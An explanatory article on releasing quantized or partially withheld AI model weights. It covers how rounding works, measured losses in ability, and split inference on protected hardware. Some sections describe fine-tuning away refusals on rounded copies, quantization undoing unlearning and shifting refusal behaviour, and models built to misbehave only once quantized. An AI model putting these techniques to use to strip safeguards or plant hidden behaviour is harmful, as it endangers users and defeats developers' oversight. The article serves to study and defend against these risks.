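# Releasing quantized or partial AI model weights as a middle path between open and closed release

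## What quantized and partial releases are

A quantized release of an AI model is a copy in which the developer has rounded the model's numbers so that they take up less space. A partial release is a copy that lacks some of the model's parts. Both are among a few options between publishing the whole model for anyone to download and keeping all of it on the developer's own servers. These options attract interest because a downloaded model runs on someone else's computer, which makes it both useful and hard to control.

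### The parts of a model

A language model consists of weights, which are numbers learned in training, and an architecture, which is the fixed plan of the calculation that uses them. *Quantization from the ground up*, a beginner's guide from the software company ngrok, gives the simplest example, in which an input of 2.0 is multiplied by a single weight of 0.5 to produce an output of 1.0. Real models chain billions of these steps together in dozens of layers, and each layer takes the output of the one before as its input. Anyone who has the architecture and all the weights can run the model without anything more from the developer. But the calculation can't be completed if even one layer is missing, so a developer can prevent others from running the model by withholding a small part of it.

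The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how models are trained in stages. In pre-training, the model works through billions or trillions of examples, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, developers refine the base model into the product people use by rewarding good answers, penalising bad ones and training the model to refuse dangerous requests. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars and produces a file of weights that would fit on a portable disk.

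Anyone who has that file can keep training the model. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data, takes far less computing than pre-training. A lighter variant freezes the model's own weights and trains a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) uses as its yardstick an adapter one percent the size of the model it modifies, which would be 700 million weights for a model with 70 billion.

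Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. It doesn't require access to the teacher's weights. The Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller models on reasoning written out by its own R1 model. A competitor can attempt the same with any model it can query, including one offered only through a fully closed service.

### From closed servers to downloadable files

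Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted release options into six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged access, hosted access, access through a cloud service or programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. Bengio and colleagues use a similar seven-level scale, with a separate level for services that let customers fine-tune a model on the developer's machines. Their examples range from Google's Flamingo, which outsiders could not use, to Claude 4 and GPT-5, which customers use over the internet, to Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1, which anyone can download. Models in this last group are called open-weight models because their complete working weights are available to everyone, though their training data and code usually are not.

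The most important step in opening a model is letting people download it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five properties that set downloadable models apart: more people can access them, users can customize them more deeply, users can run them locally, and developers can neither withdraw them nor see how they are used. Conditions on who may download a model help little. Meta put such conditions on its first LLaMA model in early 2023, and Kapoor and colleagues cite that release as evidence of how hard they are to enforce.

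Neither scale has a step for a quantized copy or for locked weights, because both sort releases by who gets access and how, while these forms differ in what the downloaded file contains. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to covering them by asking developers and standards bodies to work out the risks of releasing different combinations of a model's components.

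A quantized release includes every weight, but in rounded form. A partial release leaves out some weights that the model needs for full function, such as an adapter or a few layers. *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies semi-open deployment, in which the user has open access to most of the layers and the rest run on the user's premises inside protected hardware meant to keep their weights secret.

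With locked weights, the developer publishes all the weights, but only people with a key or permission can use the model's full abilities. In the design of El Feghali and colleagues, the key is a list of instructions for rearranging about five percent of the weights. The file behaves like an ordinary model as published, and gains further abilities when the weights are rearranged according to the key.

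| Form of release | What the user holds | What the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Nothing | Everything, including all use of the model |
| Hosted access | An account | All weights, and a view of every request |
| Hosted fine-tuning | An account with a customized version behind it | All weights, including the customized ones |
| Partial release | Most of the weights | Some layers, or an adapter |
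| Locked weights | All the weights, with limited function | The key |
| Quantized copy alone | Every weight, rounded | The exact values |
| Open weights at full precision | Every weight in the usual 16-bit form | Usually the training data and code |
| Fully open | Weights, data and code | Nothing |

The middle rows are only roughly in order, and the order doesn't show that quantized and partial releases differ in kind. A quantized copy already meets the definition of an open-weight model because it is complete and works, whereas a partial release does not meet it.

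Developers have other ways to hold something back, and it is easy to confuse them with these. The commonest is to publish a smaller or separate model. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b for download in August 2025 while customers reached GPT-5 only through its servers. Downloading gpt-oss gives nobody a piece of GPT-5, so there is no incomplete or blurred GPT-5 for anyone to restore. A quantized copy, by contrast, is the withheld model, only coarser. (Publishing a base model and keeping the post-trained version is closer to the gpt-oss case, because the base model runs perfectly well by itself.)

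In a staged release, the developer gives the model to progressively larger groups and watches for problems. If the last stage is a public download of the full weights, the result is an ordinary open-weight release, only delayed. Hosted fine-tuning lets users change the model's behaviour without ever holding any of its weights. Kapoor and colleagues found such services more restrictive and more costly than working on downloaded weights. The developer also decides which training methods to allow and can close a user's account.

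### Quantization by hand

Quantization means storing each weight with fewer bits, by rounding it to one of a small set of values. The usual starting point is 16 bits per weight, "full precision" in the sense that matters here, and 16 bits can form 65,536 different patterns. Four bits can form only 16. To make 16 values go a long way, a program takes a small group of weights, picks a step size that suits them, and records how many steps each weight lies from zero. Levine, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Llamas on the Web*, give the rule for most formats in llama.cpp, a free program that people use to run models on ordinary computers. Without an optional offset, it is

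$$q = \mathrm{round}\left(\frac{w}{s}\right), \qquad \hat{w} = s \cdot q$$

where *w* is the original weight, *s* the step, *q* the integer that goes into the file, and *ŵ* the value that the program reads back. With a step of 0.10, four weights come out like this:

| Original weight | Weight ÷ step | Stored integer | Read back | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| −0.31 | −3.1 | −3 | −0.30 | 0.01 |
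| 0.12 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

No error exceeds 0.05, or half a step, because each weight is rounded to the nearest multiple of the step. This limit holds as long as every weight lies within the range that the integers cover. Small weights change most in proportion to their size. The 0.04 became zero, so its connection no longer has any effect.

*Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) treats quantization errors as spread evenly between minus half a step and plus half a step. Their average is then zero and their variance is the step squared divided by 12, so a step of 0.10 gives a typical error of about 0.03. Each extra bit roughly halves the step, which cuts the variance to about a quarter.

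The step is 0.10 because the largest weight in the group, 0.70, is divided by 7, the largest integer in this 4-bit scheme. If the group had a fifth weight of 7.00, the step would have to be 1.00, the 0.70 would come back as 1.00, and the other three would become zero. Trained models do contain a few such outliers, so weights are quantized in small groups, usually of 32 to 256 according to ngrok, and an outlier distorts only its own group. Some formats also store an offset for each group, which helps when most of its weights fall on one side of zero.

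The price of small groups is that each needs its own step, or scale, in the file. One common layout, which docs.rs' *oxillama-quant 0.1.0* documents for programmers, packs 32 weights into 18 bytes: 16 bytes for the 4-bit integers and 2 bytes for a 16-bit scale. That makes 4.5 bits per weight where the name promises four. For a model with 70 billion weights, the sums are

$$70 \times 10^9 \times \frac{16}{8} = 140 \text{ GB}, \qquad 70 \times 10^9 \times \frac{4.5}{8} \approx 39 \text{ GB}.$$

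Actual files are somewhat larger because the formats keep a few sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. Running the model also takes more memory for the text it is processing. Still, 140 GB requires several data-centre chips, while a single well-equipped desktop machine can handle 39 GB.

Nobody can compute the original weights from the rounded copy. A stored 1 in the example stands for any weight between 0.05 and 0.15. In the standard 16-bit format, about 1,600 different numbers lie in that interval, and the file doesn't record which one was the original. *AMS-QUANT* (2025), a paper on a related family of formats, also calls rounding irreversible and attributes quantization error to it. For the 70-billion-weight model, rounding discards about 100 GB of the original 140 GB, and anyone who wanted the exact weights would have to get that information elsewhere.

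But the holder of the copy knows every original weight to within half a step. The developer has kept back the fine detail of each number, but the copy has every layer and every connection. The program multiplies the integers by their scales and carries out the same calculation as before. Some rounding errors are positive and others negative, so they partly cancel when each node adds up its inputs. How much ability survives depends on the number of bits and on the task, but at moderate settings the copy is a complete working model, and people treat it as one. Kurt notes that most uses of llama.cpp rely on quantized files. In May 2026, Levine and colleagues counted 177,691 models in the program's file format on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models.

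Anyone with a model's full weights can quantize them, so a quantized copy of an already public model is a convenience. Releasing quantized weights is a middle path only when the developer withholds the full-precision originals.

The second concerns models designed to be released at low precision. Developers can train or finish a model in a low-bit format so that its weights adapt to the rounding. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b comes in a 4-bit format of this kind, and the Bonsai family uses as little as one bit per weight. The small file in a native low-precision release like these is not evidence that the developer withheld a better version.

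### Why a developer would stop halfway

The demand for local models is clearest where data must stay on site. *From Overloaded to Guaranteed* (2026), a paper on running models on an organization's own machines, uses the example of a mid-sized hospital whose server handles 15 requests a second for 12 hours a day, or about 648,000 a day, for work such as triage and record-keeping. The paper gives cost and privacy as the reasons to run this work in-house. Privacy is a reason for some caution about outside services, since Levine and colleagues cite a study which found that many leading AI companies keep users' conversations and train on them by default.

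*MITRA* (2026) describes a smaller case, a physics collaboration's assistant that searches internal documents and must not leak unpublished results. It runs on the group's own servers, whose graphics cards include one with 15 GB of memory. The model, Mistral-7B, has 7.2 billion weights, so at 16 bits per weight it would take up 14.4 GB and leave almost no memory for computation. The group instead uses a copy with weights rounded to 4 bits, which takes up about 4 GB at 4.5 bits per weight.

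Research and customization are also reasons to release weights. Some research on the inner workings and safety of models is impossible without them. Closed services also retire old models, after which nobody can repeat experiments on them. A quantized copy is as good as the original for repeating experiments, since the file never changes. As examples of customization, Bengio and colleagues mention adapting models to minority languages, legal drafting and medical notes, which the original developer may never do.

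These points favor publishing the full weights, but developers also have reasons to release less, starting with money. A company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model may not want competitors to get it for free, and if it installs the model on a customer's premises, it has to worry about theft. Huang and colleagues start from the conflict between a customer who wants privacy and the freedom to customize the model and a developer who wants to keep its weights secret.

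Misuse is the other large reason, because users can fine-tune away the refusals of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall it or push out a fix. Seger and colleagues concluded that some highly capable models would be too risky to open-source, at least at first, and recommended staged release and controlled access for researchers. El Feghali and colleagues object to the usual remedy of suppressing dangerous abilities before release, because it takes those abilities from every user to guard against a few. Their locked weights are meant to give the public the general model and let an authorized laboratory, for example, also use its advanced virology abilities. A quantized release, by contrast, gives every user the same reduced-precision weights.

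Finally, a developer may be willing to release a model but want to recognize it later, for instance to enforce a licence or to find the source of a harmful variant. A file signature proves cryptographically that a file is exactly the one its signer published. Quantizing a file changes almost every byte in it, so the original signature no longer matches even when the model behaves almost as before. A model watermark is a mark that the owner plants in the model's weights or behaviour before release. Bengio and colleagues describe making such marks survive modification as an open problem. An ancestry test needs no planted mark and uses statistics to check whether one model derives from another.

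### Four questions to ask of a release

Two releases with the same label, such as "open" or "partial", can leave users in very different positions, so four questions are more useful than the labels for comparing releases.

1. Can the holder run it? The answer depends on memory and on permission. A 39 GB file may run on a machine where a 140 GB one will not, and a model with missing layers may need the developer's hardware each time it answers.
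2. Can the holder change it? Fine-tuning for a rare language and fine-tuning to strip out refusals are the same operation technically, so a yes here is both a benefit and a risk.
3. Can the holder recover what the developer withheld? This needs care, because recovering the numbers and recovering the function are different feats. The exact weights behind a rounded file are out of reach by calculation. A set of other weights that does the same work may not be, and an outsider might obtain it through further training, or through distillation of the part that the developer kept. The cost of doing so then matters more than whether it is possible in principle.
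4. Can anyone trace it to its source? An unaltered file is the easy case. The harder one is a copy that a stranger has quantized, fine-tuned or merged with another model, and then published under a new name.

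## Measured effects of quantization on ability, safeguards and retraining

To measure the effect of quantization on ability, researchers test the 16-bit model and its quantized copies on the same questions and compare the scores. A drop from 60 to 57 percent correct is a loss of three percentage points.

### Eight bits and four bits

Quantizing to 8 bits has little measured effect on ability. Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025), in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, tested five models from two 2024 families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, on 9,700 examples. Both of their 8-bit methods lowered scores by less than one point on average. Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, ran more than 500,000 evaluations on the Llama 3.1 family and called one 8-bit format "effectively lossless". Kurtić works partly for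 the software company Red Hat, which has an interest in the result because it produces quantized models. Red Hat (2024) described its own half-million evaluations as tests of those models. But Mekala and colleagues, most of whom work at universities, found much the same thing, so Red Hat's interest is not a strong reason to doubt the result.

Some losses are larger than the average. One 8-bit copy of Llama 3.1 70B lost 11.1 points on a test in which models judge whether claims about a whole book are true.

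At 4 bits, the choice of rounding method starts to matter. Two common methods, AWQ and GPTQ, run sample text through the model to find which rounding errors would do the most damage, and adjust for them. A third, NF4, uses 16 unevenly spaced values and no sample text. Mekala and colleagues measured average losses of 1.8 points for AWQ, 2.7 for GPTQ and 6.9 for NF4. NF4 is the default 4-bit method in some of the most popular software, so many users get the method with the largest average loss without choosing it.

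Most of the damage was on long inputs. In one kind of test, the model had to find a fact hidden in a text of up to 128,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that language models read and write), about the length of a novel. At that length, the worst 4-bit results averaged 23 points below the originals. Mekala and colleagues suggest that small errors in how the model tracks word positions build up over a long text. Even here, the model mattered as much as the method. With NF4, Llama 3.1 70B lost 59 points on the multilingual version of the test, while Qwen 2.5 72B gained 0.6.

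That multilingual test covered 26 languages. English lost between 2.1 and 4.6 points at 4 bits, depending on the method. Four languages with little online text, Hindi, Sesotho, Swahili and Tamil, lost 4.7 points with AWQ and 8.4 with NF4. Other widely written languages lost 14 points with NF4, more than those four, so a lack of online text doesn't fully explain the losses. The losses are still a drawback for anyone who hopes to adapt a 4-bit release for speakers of a minority language.

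Factual writing declined less. When the models wrote short biographies, the 4-bit copies scored 1.3 to 2.1 points lower, mostly because more of their answers contained no checkable claims. Llama 3.1 70B gave such answers 29 percent of the time at 16 bits and 52 percent of the time with NF4.

### Reasoning and code

Models that work through a problem in thousands of written steps might seem especially fragile, because an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, tested this on models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. The researchers come from Tsinghua University and Huawei. Their results for a 14-billion-weight Qwen model, trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek R1 and rounded with AWQ, show where the losses fall:

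| Test | 16 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 93.9 | 93.3 | 92.6 |
| Mixed mathematics (MATH-500) | 94.6 | 94.6 | 94.0 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME-120) | 55.8 | 52.5 | 47.5 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 63.6 | 60.1 | 54.0 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 51.5 | 49.3 | 44.8 |
| Average | 71.9 | 69.9 | 66.6 |

At 3 bits, this model's score barely changes on school arithmetic but falls eight points on competition mathematics and nearly ten on science. Liu and colleagues describe 4-bit weights as near-lossless, meaning a drop of one percent or less. That slightly understates this model's loss, though its 4-bit drop in competition mathematics is only four problems out of 120.

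Quantization hurts small models more. At 3 bits, the 1.5-billion-weight model lost more than ten points on average with either rounding method, while the 32-billion-weight model lost three to five. Training history seems to matter too. On competition mathematics at 3 bits, QwQ-32B, which was trained to reason through reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), lost 15 points, while a model of the same size trained to imitate R1 lost ten. Liu and colleagues guess that reinforcement learning produces more specialized and therefore more brittle skills, but they didn't test this.

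In one of their comparisons, the 32-billion-weight models at 3 bits take up about 14.5 GB, roughly the same as a 7-billion-weight model at 16 bits, but score around 17 points higher on the programming test. A developer who publishes only a 3-bit copy of a strong model has therefore still released something much stronger than a small model of the same file size.

### Three bits, two bits and the cliff

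Tests of a 2026 model, Qwen3.8-27B, find good performance at smaller sizes than these older results would suggest. Migdał, in *Benchmarking Qwen3.8 27B quantizations*, a post on the blog of the company Quesma, spent about $3,000 on rented chips to run rounded copies through tests of science, instruction-following and programming. The labels on such files understate the bits actually stored, so it helps to work out the real average from the file size:

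$$\text{bits per weight} \approx 16 \times \frac{\text{size of the rounded file}}{55\ \text{GB}}$$

| Label | File size | Bits per weight | Result against the 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 29 GB | 8.4 | Little difference in science or instruction-following |
| 4-bit | 17 GB | 4.9 | Little difference in any of the three |
| 2-bit | 10.7 GB | 3.1 | Same at instruction-following, a bit lower in science, clearly lower in programming |
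| 1-bit | 6.2 GB | 1.8 | Near random guessing in science |

The file labelled 2-bit holds about three bits per weight. Migdał puts this version's programming score level with those of two closed models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It wrote about a quarter more text to solve the same problems. At 1 bit, longer reasoning lowered the scores because the model more often hit the length limit before answering.

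How much could such a test miss? The programming test, Terminal-Bench 2.1, has 89 tasks. If two models each pass about 70 percent of them, and we treat the two runs as independent, the margin of error on the difference between them is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3}{89}} \approx 0.13,$$

or about 13 points. Both models face the same tasks, which narrows the margin somewhat. Still, a real loss of five points at 4 bits could easily go unnoticed, and "no difference" in a test of this size means no large difference.

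ByteShape's *ShapeLearn-Lite Held Up. ShapeLearn Did Better* (2026) adds results below 4 bits for the same model. ByteShape makes quantized models and offers to optimize models for customers, and its own files scored highest, so the differences among the other makers' files are more informative. In files of about 2.5 to 2.8 bits per weight, the combined score ranged from 80 to 96 percent of the 16-bit model's. At 3.5 bits, a file from an academic laboratory in Austria reached 99.4 percent. Some of the variation is probably noise, since a 4.8-bit file from the distributor Unsloth scored 97.0 percent, while Unsloth's 4.1-bit file scored 99.2 percent.

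Distributors often advertise a different measure, the share of cases in which the quantized copy picks the same next token as the original. Unsloth reports about 72 percent for its 1-bit Qwen3.8-27B, the same kind of file that scored near chance in Migdał's science test. Answers contain many tokens, and if each had an independent 72 percent chance of matching, ten in a row would match only about 4 percent of the time. Many mismatches are harmless changes of wording, but a mismatch can also be a wrong digit. Unsloth concedes that the single-token figure isn't a good guide to actual use, and now also compares runs of 32 tokens.

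Quantization can also make a model use more tokens per answer, which accuracy scores don't show. *Quantized endpoints charge less per token but more per answer*, a post by collectgarbage on a personal blog, compared hosting companies on the marketplace OpenRouter. The developer of GLM 5.2 released it at 8 bits, and some hosts cut it to 4. The 4-bit versions used 6 percent more tokens per problem and sometimes kept generating until they hit the limit, and customers pay for every token. DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose developer trained it for 4-bit use, behaved much more consistently. So results for models quantized after training may be a poor guide to models trained for low precision.

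### What happens to refusals

Good scores on knowledge tests are weak evidence that quantization has left a model's refusals intact. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B lost only 1.7 percent on a test of medical knowledge at 4 bits, the best result in the comparison. Yet the share of harmful medical requests it refused fell from 37.3 to 30.7 percent, a drop of about one sixth. Refusals weakened substantially in only two of the five models, though. At 16 bits, refusal rates ranged from 10.2 to 74.9 percent across the models, a far larger difference than any change that quantization caused.

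In other audits, the direction of quantization's effect on safety varies. Kaya (2026) reviews several in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* An audit of 66 quantized copies by Kharinaev and colleagues found no method that was consistently the safest. Another, by Kadadekar, found that refusal rates changed by up to 57 points with some methods, but by no more than three with Q4_K_M, a popular llama.cpp format that uses about 5 bits per weight.

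Kaya then tested a possible reason for the disagreement. Any disturbance of the weights as large as 4-bit rounding might push a given model in the same direction, in which case the audits would disagree simply because they studied different models. Or the direction might depend on the exact pattern of rounding errors. Kaya measured how often three models with 3 to 4 billion weights complied with harmful requests before and after rounding. Single answers are unreliable because a rounded model words most of its replies differently, so the study compared overall rates and used 8-bit copies as a control.

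At 4 bits, one model complied with harmful requests more often and another less often. When Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant reply, the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B gave harmful content 24.2 percent of the time, up from 18.0, as judged by a model. By Kaya's own labels, which also counted replies that had only begun to comply, the increase was 19.4 points, with a wide margin of error. Llama-3.2-3B was tested on 400 prompts written to trick it into helping, with no words supplied, and complied 34.8 percent of the time at 4 bits, down from 45.0. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so the drop was not clearly an improvement. The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change, and nor did any 8-bit copy after correction for the number of tests.

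Kaya made copies with artificial errors to separate the effect of the errors' size from that of their pattern. Some had the real rounding errors shuffled into different positions, and others had random noise of equal size. The effects of these artificial errors averaged close to zero, unlike those of the real 4-bit copies. Flipping the sign of every real error tended to flip the effect, and doubling the errors enlarged it. The direction of the effect therefore depended on the pattern of errors, so two 4-bit copies of one model can differ in how readily they refuse. Neither of the two affected models shifted when quantized with Q4_K_M.

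The most worrying result for developers came from a copy of Llama-3.2-3B with only half the usual error. It already complied 5.8 points less often, even though its ability to predict ordinary text, the standard quick check on a rounded model, had barely changed. The study covers only small models, so it doesn't establish a general rule about 4-bit safety. But it does give developers a good reason to test the file that people will download, since a safety evaluation of the 16-bit original may not hold for it.

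### Knowledge that comes back

Instead of relying on refusals, a developer can try to remove the dangerous knowledge itself through *unlearning*, which is further training that makes a model lose specific material while keeping the rest. Unlearning usually changes each weight very little, so rounding the weights can undo it.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested six unlearning methods on models that had learned either BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. With the methods that also tried to protect the model's other knowledge, models retained an average of 21 percent of the target material at 16 bits and 83 percent after rounding to 4 bits. In one case, the researchers gave the model the start of a passage and scored how closely its continuation matched the original. The model scored 99.8 before unlearning and 13.0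 after. An 8-bit copy of the unlearned model scored 12.4, but a 4-bit copy scored 75.6. The quantization methods AWQ and GPTQ gave much the same results as simple rounding.

The arithmetic of rounding explains most of this. Take a weight of 0.12 and a step of 0.10, and suppose that unlearning moves the weight to 0.09. Both values round to 0.10, so the rounded file has no trace of the change. More generally, if weights lie evenly across each step, then a change of size *δ* alters the stored integer with probability

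$$P = \frac{|\delta|}{s} \qquad \text{for } |\delta| < s,$$

where *s* is the step. *QUAIL* (2026) found that over 99.9 percent of the weights landed on the same 4-bit value with and without unlearning. By the formula, the typical change was then less than a thousandth of a step. An 8-bit step is one sixteenth as wide, so sixteen times as many changes register, which fits the finding that 8-bit copies mostly stay unlearned.

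Making bigger changes to the model also damages knowledge it should keep. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, a crude method that did nothing to protect other knowledge still suppressed the novels at 4 bits, but the model then scored zero on related questions it was supposed to answer. Their own remedy makes large changes only to the parts of the model most involved in the unwanted material. With it, the 4-bit score for continuing the novels fell from 75.6 to 16.4 in the case above, but the score for knowledge the model should have kept also fell, from 51.3 to 35.5.

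More recent unlearning methods hold up better under quantization. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) concentrates the change in an adapter, so that it is large enough to survive rounding. On the novels, one version raised the usefulness of the 4-bit model from 50.2 to 58.1. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports scores of 0.9 to 28.8 on four measures of remaining knowledge at 4 bits, compared with 38.1 to 94.0 for a model that had never unlearned anything. A model trained from the start without the material scores 14.0 to 35.4, so the method works about as well as never teaching the material. However, *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) describes many unlearning methods as still vulnerable to quantization.

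This is a serious problem for a developer who plans to publish only a 4-bit copy. If the developer removes hazardous knowledge from the 16-bit weights, checks those weights and then rounds them to 4 bits, the rounding may restore the knowledge. Publishing the 16-bit weights instead doesn't avoid the problem, because any user can round them. The tests on news and novels involve memorized text, and a practical skill may not return as fully, but a developer could find out with little extra work by repeating the check on the 4-bit weights.

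Quantization can also bring out deliberately planted behaviour. Egashira and colleagues showed in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) that a model can look harmless at full precision and misbehave once a user quantizes it. A 2025 follow-up by the same group showed the same for GGUF, the file format that llama.cpp uses. The danger is greatest when a stranger publishes the full weights and users quantize them, because people who inspect the published file see only the harmless version. When the developer publishes the quantized weights, testers at least examine the same weights that users run.

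### Training on top of a rounded model

Rounded weights are awkward to train directly. Training works by many tiny nudges, and a nudge smaller than half a step usually leaves the stored integer where it was, for the same reason that unlearning washes out. The usual answer is to leave the rounded weights alone and train an adapter beside them. Tim Dettmers and colleagues popularized this approach in 2023 under the name QLoRA. For each layer that has an adapter, the calculation is

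$$y = \hat{W}x + BAx$$

where *x* is the layer's input, *Ŵ* its frozen 4-bit weights, and *A* and *B* two small tables of 16-bit numbers. On each training step, the program expands the 4-bit weights to 16 bits for the calculation, compares the model's output with the desired one, and works out how each number in *A* and *B* should change to reduce the error. It then updates *A* and *B* and leaves *Ŵ* as it was. *B* starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the behaviour of the rounded model.

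The saving is in memory. Ordinary fine-tuning needs about 12 bytes per weight: two for the weight, two for the direction in which to change it, and eight for running averages that steady the process. With 70 billion weights and an adapter one percent of that size, the sums are

$$70 \times 12 = 840\ \text{GB}, \qquad 39 + 0.7 \times 12 \approx 47\ \text{GB},$$

before the memory for the text itself. The first figure calls for a rack of data-centre chips, and the second for one or two. Dettmers and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-weight model on a single chip with 48 GB, and reported that the method matched 16-bit fine-tuning on the benchmarks they used. Part of the reason may be that the adapter learns with the rounding errors already in place, so it can correct for some of them.

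Those were 2023 models and tests, and parity on them doesn't guarantee parity on long reasoning or rare languages, where rounding does the most harm. But the method is now routine enough that Unsloth encourages people to fine-tune Qwen3.8 from its rounded files.

A holder with more memory can also retrain every weight, not just adapters, by first writing the rounded values back out as ordinary 16-bit numbers. This doesn't restore the detail lost in rounding, but it produces a file that normal training software accepts. Kaya built such files as a check, and their first token matched that of the real 4-bit model on at least 99.5 percent of prompts. Publishing only a 4-bit copy therefore doesn't stop a user from teaching the model a new language or training away its refusals.

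### Whether rounding can separate safe from dangerous ability

None of the bit widths measured removes dangerous ability while preserving useful ability. Simple rounding depends only on the size of each weight and its neighbours. AWQ and GPTQ also use sample text, but only to keep the quantized model close to the original, so none of these methods distinguishes dangerous abilities from useful ones. At 8 bits, models keep nearly all their ability. At 4 bits they keep most of it, but they do worse on long texts and in some languages, which would hurt ordinary users at least as much as attackers. At around 3 bits, they begin to lose difficult reasoning and programming but still do well on easy tasks.

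Because quantization hurts hard tasks more than easy ones, a 3-bit copy is probably worse than the original at helping someone plan a serious attack, while most everyday requests are easy and suffer less. But the copy is also worse at debugging software and reading long contracts, which are among the main reasons to want a strong local model. It is still far better than a small model of the same file size, so a developer who wants to limit what the public can do would get more from releasing a smaller, unquantized model. None of these comparisons measured skills such as designing pathogens at each bit width, so quantization could weaken those skills selectively, but nothing about how rounding works gives a reason to expect that.

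Researchers who receive only a quantized copy can still run experiments on the model's inner workings. Kaya reports that Chhabra and Khalili (2025) found that the internal pattern most closely tied to refusal was almost unchanged in 8-bit and AWQ copies. But researchers can't infer much about how the withheld original answers a particular question. In Kaya's first test, between 65 and 93 percent of replies at 8 bits differed somewhere from the original's, and a 4-bit copy differs more.

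When a developer releases only the rounded weights, outsiders also can't compare them with the 16-bit originals. Every finding above depended on having both, and Kaya recommends testing each rounded copy against its original. Without the original, if the model refuses a harmless request or answers a harmful one, outsiders can't tell whether the developer trained it to do that or the rounding caused it.

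## Experiments that withhold some of a model's layers

Quantization slightly reduces the precision of every weight. A developer can instead release most of the weights unchanged and withhold a few whole layers. The user can still get answers from the model if the missing layers run on the developer's server or in protected hardware on the user's own premises.

### How a split model produces a token

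Split inference means running one model across two computers. Suppose the user holds the first and last layers and a server holds the middle ones. To produce each token:

1. The user's computer runs the first layers, which turn the latest token into a long list of numbers.
2. It sends that list to the server.
3. The server runs the hidden layers and sends back a new list.
4. The user's computer runs the last layers and picks the next token.

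The new token then enters the first layer, and the cycle repeats. Each token therefore requires a round trip to the withheld layers, wherever they are in the model.

Cunningham (2026), in *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, timed this arrangement with Mistral 7B. A desktop graphics card ran the first two and last two of the model's 32 layers, and a rented data-centre chip ran the other 28. Each list has 4,096 two-byte numbers, so only about 8 KB crossed the network in each direction per token. A 70-billion-weight model would need 16 KB.

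The delay matters more. A token took 120 milliseconds, of which the network accounted for 77, the desktop card for 26, the rented chip for 16 and packing the data for 1. Everything except the network comes to about 43 milliseconds, so the speed is roughly

$$\text{tokens per second} = \frac{1000}{\text{network delay in ms} + 43}.$$

That gives 8.3 tokens per second, against about 39 when the desktop card ran the whole model. A 1,000-token answer would take two minutes instead of 26 seconds, although the two machines would exchange only about 16 MB. With a closer server and a 20-millisecond delay, the formula gives 15.9 tokens per second. Cunningham also tried guessing several tokens ahead, so that one trip could confirm more than one, but this raised the speed only to 9.3 tokens per second.

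### What the other computer can read

Cunningham wanted to keep a user's text from a cloud company, rather than a developer's weights from a user. But withholding layers raises both problems, because a hospital that rents the missing layers on a developer's server has to send that server data derived from its patients' records.

The lists of numbers carry the text with them. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different prompts almost surely produce different internal values, so the values identify the prompt. In Cunningham's own test, a simple program recovered about 59 percent of the tokens from the values after two layers, and 35 percent after eight. A stronger method did much better on Qwen3-8B: *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) reports recovery of 98 to 99 percent at layer 1 and still 83 to 84 percent at layer 10. (The paper's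 own defence brings this below 2 percent.)

Cunningham's privacy argument depends on the cloud company not having the user's layers. A partial release doesn't meet that condition, because the developer trained those layers and has a copy. The user could change them by fine-tuning, but how much this would help is untested. If the developer withholds the first layers, the user also has to send the server plain text.

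Running the withheld layers on the developer's server protects the weights but exposes the user's data to the developer. An organization that can't send its data outside needs those layers on site.

### Protected hardware on site

The usual tool is a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. Before sending the weights, the developer can check a signed report from the hardware showing which software is running.

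Why not put the whole model in there? Huang and colleagues start from the premise that enclosing a large model entirely would be prohibitively slow, which is their reason for hiding only a few layers. Measurements on newer chips make that premise doubtful:

| Measurement | Chip | Loss of speed with the whole model protected |
|---|---|---|
| *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) | Nvidia H100 | 4 to 8 percent |
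| *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference* (2026) | Nvidia H100 | 18 and 21 percent, for two models |
| Asad and Grunseid (2026) | Nvidia B200 | 1 to 3 percent when well configured |

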